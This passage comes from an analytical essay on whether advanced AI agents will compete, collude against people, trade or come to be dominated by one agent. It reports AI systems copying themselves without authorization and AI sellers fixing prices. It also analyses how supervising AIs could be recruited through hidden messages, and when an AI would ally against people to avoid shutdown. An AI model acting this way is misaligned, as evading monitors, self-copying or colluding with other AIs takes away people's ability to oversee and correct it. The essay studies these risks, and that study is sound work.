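Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that AI development resembles the breeding of domestic animals. Wild animals that fight for food and territory may leave more offspring, but people have made many dogs gentle by not breeding aggressive ones. Developers likewise decide which AIs to copy, change or abandon. Competition between developers does not alter this, because a developer can compete by offering obedient and reliable agents.

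Boudry and Friederich concede that breeders can want aggression, as with fighting dogs or military AI, and that AIs that copied themselves without supervision could become dangerous in the way Hendrycks fears. Boudry writes in his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments.

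The two sides disagree about how safe breeding is and how long it will last. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeders of complex AIs can judge them only by their behavior, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If an agent misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss the problem about 90% of the time, but a million copies doing one task each will misbehave about 100 times. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behavior, but the copying could let AIs escape from breeding into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators still have no measurable way to tell when a system is close to escaping.

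The comparison with breeding is a good argument against the claim that competition must make AIs selfish, but a weaker one against the claim that AIs will fight each other. A guard dog can be obedient and still attack strangers, and a company might well prefer an agent that obeys its owner and cheats other owners' agents.

The argument for selfishness therefore assumes that all agents face the same pressure, and that this pressure rewards taking from others. But a hospital may drop an agent that lies to suppliers, while a trading firm makes more copies of it. Honest and dishonest agents could both remain common as long as their users want different things. Even if all users rewarded the same behavior, both kinds could still persist if each does better when it is rare, as in the hawk-dove game.

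### AIs will unite against people

Some researchers have proposed keeping powerful AIs under control by setting them against each other. An AI that supervises another has no obvious reason to protect it, and people can choose conditions in which reporting misbehavior pays. The opposing argument is that even hostile AIs would cooperate against people:

1. Several powerful AIs will have goals that conflict with people's goals and with one another's.
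2. People will hold resources that the AIs want, or will be able to shut the AIs down.
3. The AIs will be able to negotiate with each other much faster and more precisely than with people.
4. Therefore, the AIs will make deals with each other at people's expense.

History offers some support. European powers fought each other repeatedly but still divided much of Africa between them, and they didn't need to be loyal to each other to do it. A local ruler might offer to help one power against another, but the two powers met each other far more often than they met the ruler, so they could learn of the offer and make a better one. AI sellers have done something similar on a small scale in the vending contest, where rivals exchanged messages and fixed prices without their customers taking part.

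Defenders of mutual supervision can reply that people are possible allies too. Suppose there are two AIs, A and B, and a group of people, and any two of the three can take control of 100 units. If A and B ally and take 50 each, people get nothing. But people could offer A 60 to change sides and keep 40 for themselves, which would be better for both. B could then make a better offer to either of them. Whoever is left out of an alliance can always do this, so nothing in this example makes the AIs natural partners.

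The premise about negotiation can change that. Suppose delays and misunderstandings reduce the value of an alliance with people from 100 units to v. People can then tempt one of two equal AI partners to leave only if v is above 50. If the AIs are unequal and B gets 30 units, people can tempt B away whenever v is above 30. So AIs are safe partners for each other only if communication with people is very poor, and it must be even poorer if the AIs divide the gains unequally. That may be realistic for AIs that think thousands of times faster than people, but not for current agents, which people can instruct in plain language.

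#### After the common obstacle is gone

An alliance against people also has to hold together after it wins. Suppose A and the people hold 35 units each and B holds 30. A promises B half of the 100 units the two AIs will have if they take the people's share. Once the people are powerless, nothing stops A from fighting B for more, though, as before, each side would lose 10 units in a fight.

| A's chance of beating B | B's share before the alliance | B's share in a later deal with A |
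|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 40 to 60 |
| 80% | 30 | 10 to 30 |

Evenly matched AIs both gain from the alliance, even if neither trusts the other's promises. But if A has an 80% chance of winning, it will not accept less than 70, so B ends up with no more than it started with and probably less. B should therefore refuse to join, and should want the people to remain strong enough to restrain A.

B might join anyway if it expected people to shut it down. If it expects 20 units under A, and people would shut it down with probability s, it prefers the alliance when 30(1 − s) is less than 20, which means s is above one-third. It might also join if A could bind itself to share, for example by building a joint successor with B. An alliance between unequal AIs therefore requires either that they expect people to shut them down or that they can make binding deals, and the second condition is the disputed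 premise of the first argument.

Mutual supervision has weaknesses. AIs could hide messages in ordinary text or code, and the first one a supervising AI decodes might be an offer to join the others. People could also lose to AIs that never form an alliance. The Spanish conquerors of the Americas sometimes fought one another during their conquests, but this did not save the people they conquered.

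The argument assumes that people are an obstacle to every AI. An AI that shares its user's goals would have reason to defend that user, including against other AIs, because its work would serve no purpose if the user lost all power. If only some AIs have such goals, people would probably be allied with AIs on at least one side of a conflict, and perhaps on both.

### Powerful agents will trade or keep their distance

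A more optimistic argument starts from how species and human groups already live together:

1. Powerful agents with different goals usually trade, avoid each other or ignore each other.
2. Greater capability makes trade and avoidance easier, just as it makes attack easier.
3. Nothing else about AIs makes attack more likely.
4. Therefore, AIs are unlikely to subjugate or destroy people.

Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone. People could wipe out many bees but need them to pollinate crops. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but the swimmer usually just moves away. Criminal gangs often divide up a city, although violence between them never quite stops.

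These examples are a poor sample for estimating risk. The species we can observe living together are the ones that have survived, and many of them barely compete. People can also wipe out species they pay no attention to, as they have by clearing rainforest for farmland. Supporters of the argument accept this but think people wipe out far fewer species this way than they leave alone.

The second premise is true but does not support the conclusion. Suppose an AI could use 80 units of resources to take 100 by force, or use 5 to get 50 through trade. Its net gain would be 45 from trade and only 20 from force. If greater capability halved the resources each option used, the net gain would be 60 from force and 47.5 from trade. Reducing both requirements by the same proportion can therefore shift the advantage to the option with the larger prize. In this example, that happens once they fall by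 more than a third.

Trade could also become more valuable. People do not trade with ants, although ants could do useful work in small spaces, because the two cannot communicate. AIs and people can communicate, so an AI might pay people to find a rare plant instead of building robots to search for it. Trade would protect people only while their help cost less than the AI's alternatives, and a very capable AI would probably keep finding cheaper ones.

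#### Whether power stays balanced

Using force remains harmful to the side that uses it as long as the other side can resist, so the argument assumes a lasting balance of power. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a world in which AI behavior affects how fast the human population grows, and people's responses affect how fast AIs reproduce. If people lost the ability to restrict AIs, only the AIs' influence on people would remain.

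The same question arises between AIs. *The Polarity Problem* starts from the natural thought that a single AI will become dominant if the first power-seeking AGI gains power quickly compared with the delay before the second. Suppose the power of both doubles every six months, and the first has a six-month start. The leader then always has twice the power of the other. If power doubles every month instead, the same start gives it 64 times as much. Let each AI's chance of winning equal its share of their combined power, and let a fight over 100 units cost each side 10:

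| Leader's advantage in power | Leader's chance of winning | Follower's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 67% | 23 to 43 |
| 64 times | 98% | 0 to 12 |

In the second case, the two might well live in peace, but only because the follower accepts almost any terms. *The Polarity Problem* cautions that comparing only speed and delay leaves out other factors, such as the allies the weaker side may find. The second to tenth most powerful countries could together defeat the most powerful one but seldom unite to do so, so allies do not reliably offset a large lead.

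The case for trade and avoidance is therefore reasonable when agents have similar power or want different things. The examples of bees and jellyfish don't apply when one side is far stronger and both want the same resource.

### The case against any uniform tendency

If each of these arguments works only under certain conditions, perhaps no single tendency should be expected:

1. Whether agents cooperate depends on their goals, relative power, information, ability to make commitments and chances of meeting again, as well as on how capable they are.
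2. These conditions differ between agents and between situations.
3. No known process will bring all of them to values that produce the same outcome.
4. Therefore, advanced agents should not be expected all to cooperate or all to fight.

The first premise follows from ordinary game theory, and the second describes current agents well. The third is more doubtful because it relies on the lack of a proof that agents will converge, which is not evidence that they won't. Repeated games have many equilibria, so many patterns of behavior are possible, but that doesn't mean many will occur or that they will last.

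Shared models, copying and conventions also push agents toward uniformity, and selection can too. In 8 of the 10 runs of the token market that Pilgrim and colleagues studied, every agent left at the end descended from the same founder. This never happened when just as many agents were replaced but the ones removed were chosen at random. Descendants of one founder could still differ, since each new agent received a rewritten prompt, but a lot of variety had disappeared in 25 rounds.

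A better defense of the third premise would identify processes that preserve variety, such as the advantage of being rare in hawk-dove. Shared risk may be another. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* uses a model in which individuals choose between two actions with an inherited probability and all face the same environment. Suppose that only one action works in each generation, that each is equally likely to be the one that works, and that individuals have three offspring if they choose correctly and none if they don't. A type that always takes the same action has a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten generations. In a large population of a type that chooses at random, about half the members choose correctly each time, so the population grows by half in each generation. Copies of an AI share weights and infrastructure and can therefore fail together, which could favor types whose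 copies do not all act alike. Choosing at random would not help if the copies all made the same random choices.

Even if all advanced agents became alike, they might not all cooperate or all fight, since copies of one model may fight in one situation and collude in another. Becoming alike would lead to uniform behavior only if the situations they faced changed too. Very capable agents might change those situations by building institutions that make deals binding everywhere. But they would have to agree on those institutions first, and unequal agents would want different ones.

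#### One dominant agent

A single agent could also gain control over all the others. The second premise would then be false, because there would no longer be several independent agents with different goals and power. This could happen through cooperation, as in the merger that Dai describes, or through conquest. Either way, it would be misleading to describe the lack of fighting afterwards as a tendency of advanced agents to cooperate.

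Even then, the dominant agent would probably run as many copies, which could still come into conflict or fail to coordinate. The period before that dominance is also dangerous, because agents that expect to fall far behind have reason to attack while they still can. The possibility of one dominant agent is a serious objection to predictions that agents will always be varied, but it gives little reason to expect peace before one agent dominates.

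Small exceptions to a tendency can matter a great deal in a large population. This answers a last objection, which is that denying a uniform tendency says very little because advanced agents might still have a strong tendency to cooperate, perhaps in 99.9% of their relationships. One hundred agents form 4,950 pairs. If each pair has an independent 0.1% chance of a destructive conflict in a given year, there will be about five such conflicts a year on average, and the chance of a year without any is below 1%.
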